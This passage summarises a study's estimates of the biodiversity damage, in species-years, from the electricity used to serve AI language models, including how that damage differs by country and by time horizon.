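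They measure the damage in species-years, which combine the number of species lost with how long the loss lasts. Serving 100 trillion tokens a day for a year, roughly Google's traffic in May 2026, would cause about 0.85 species-years of damage on the average American grid. By their conversion, this equals about 94,000 return flights between New York and London, counting one passenger per flight. They offer the flight comparison only to aid intuition, and the total assumes that Google's energy per token is similar to that of the open models they tested.

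The environmental damage per kilowatt-hour depends heavily on location. Of four places compared, France had the least. Damage was about 40% higher in Norway, about twice as high in the United Kingdom, and 2.6 times as high in California. The ranking by total damage differed from the rankings by carbon and by water.

Global warming's share of the damage also depends on the period counted. On the American grid, it is 89% over 100 years and 71% over 20 years. Acid pollution and ozone make up nearly all the rest of the 20-year damage. People who live near a gas-fired data centre breathe some of that pollution now, so a policy that counts only carbon would miss some of the harm to them.
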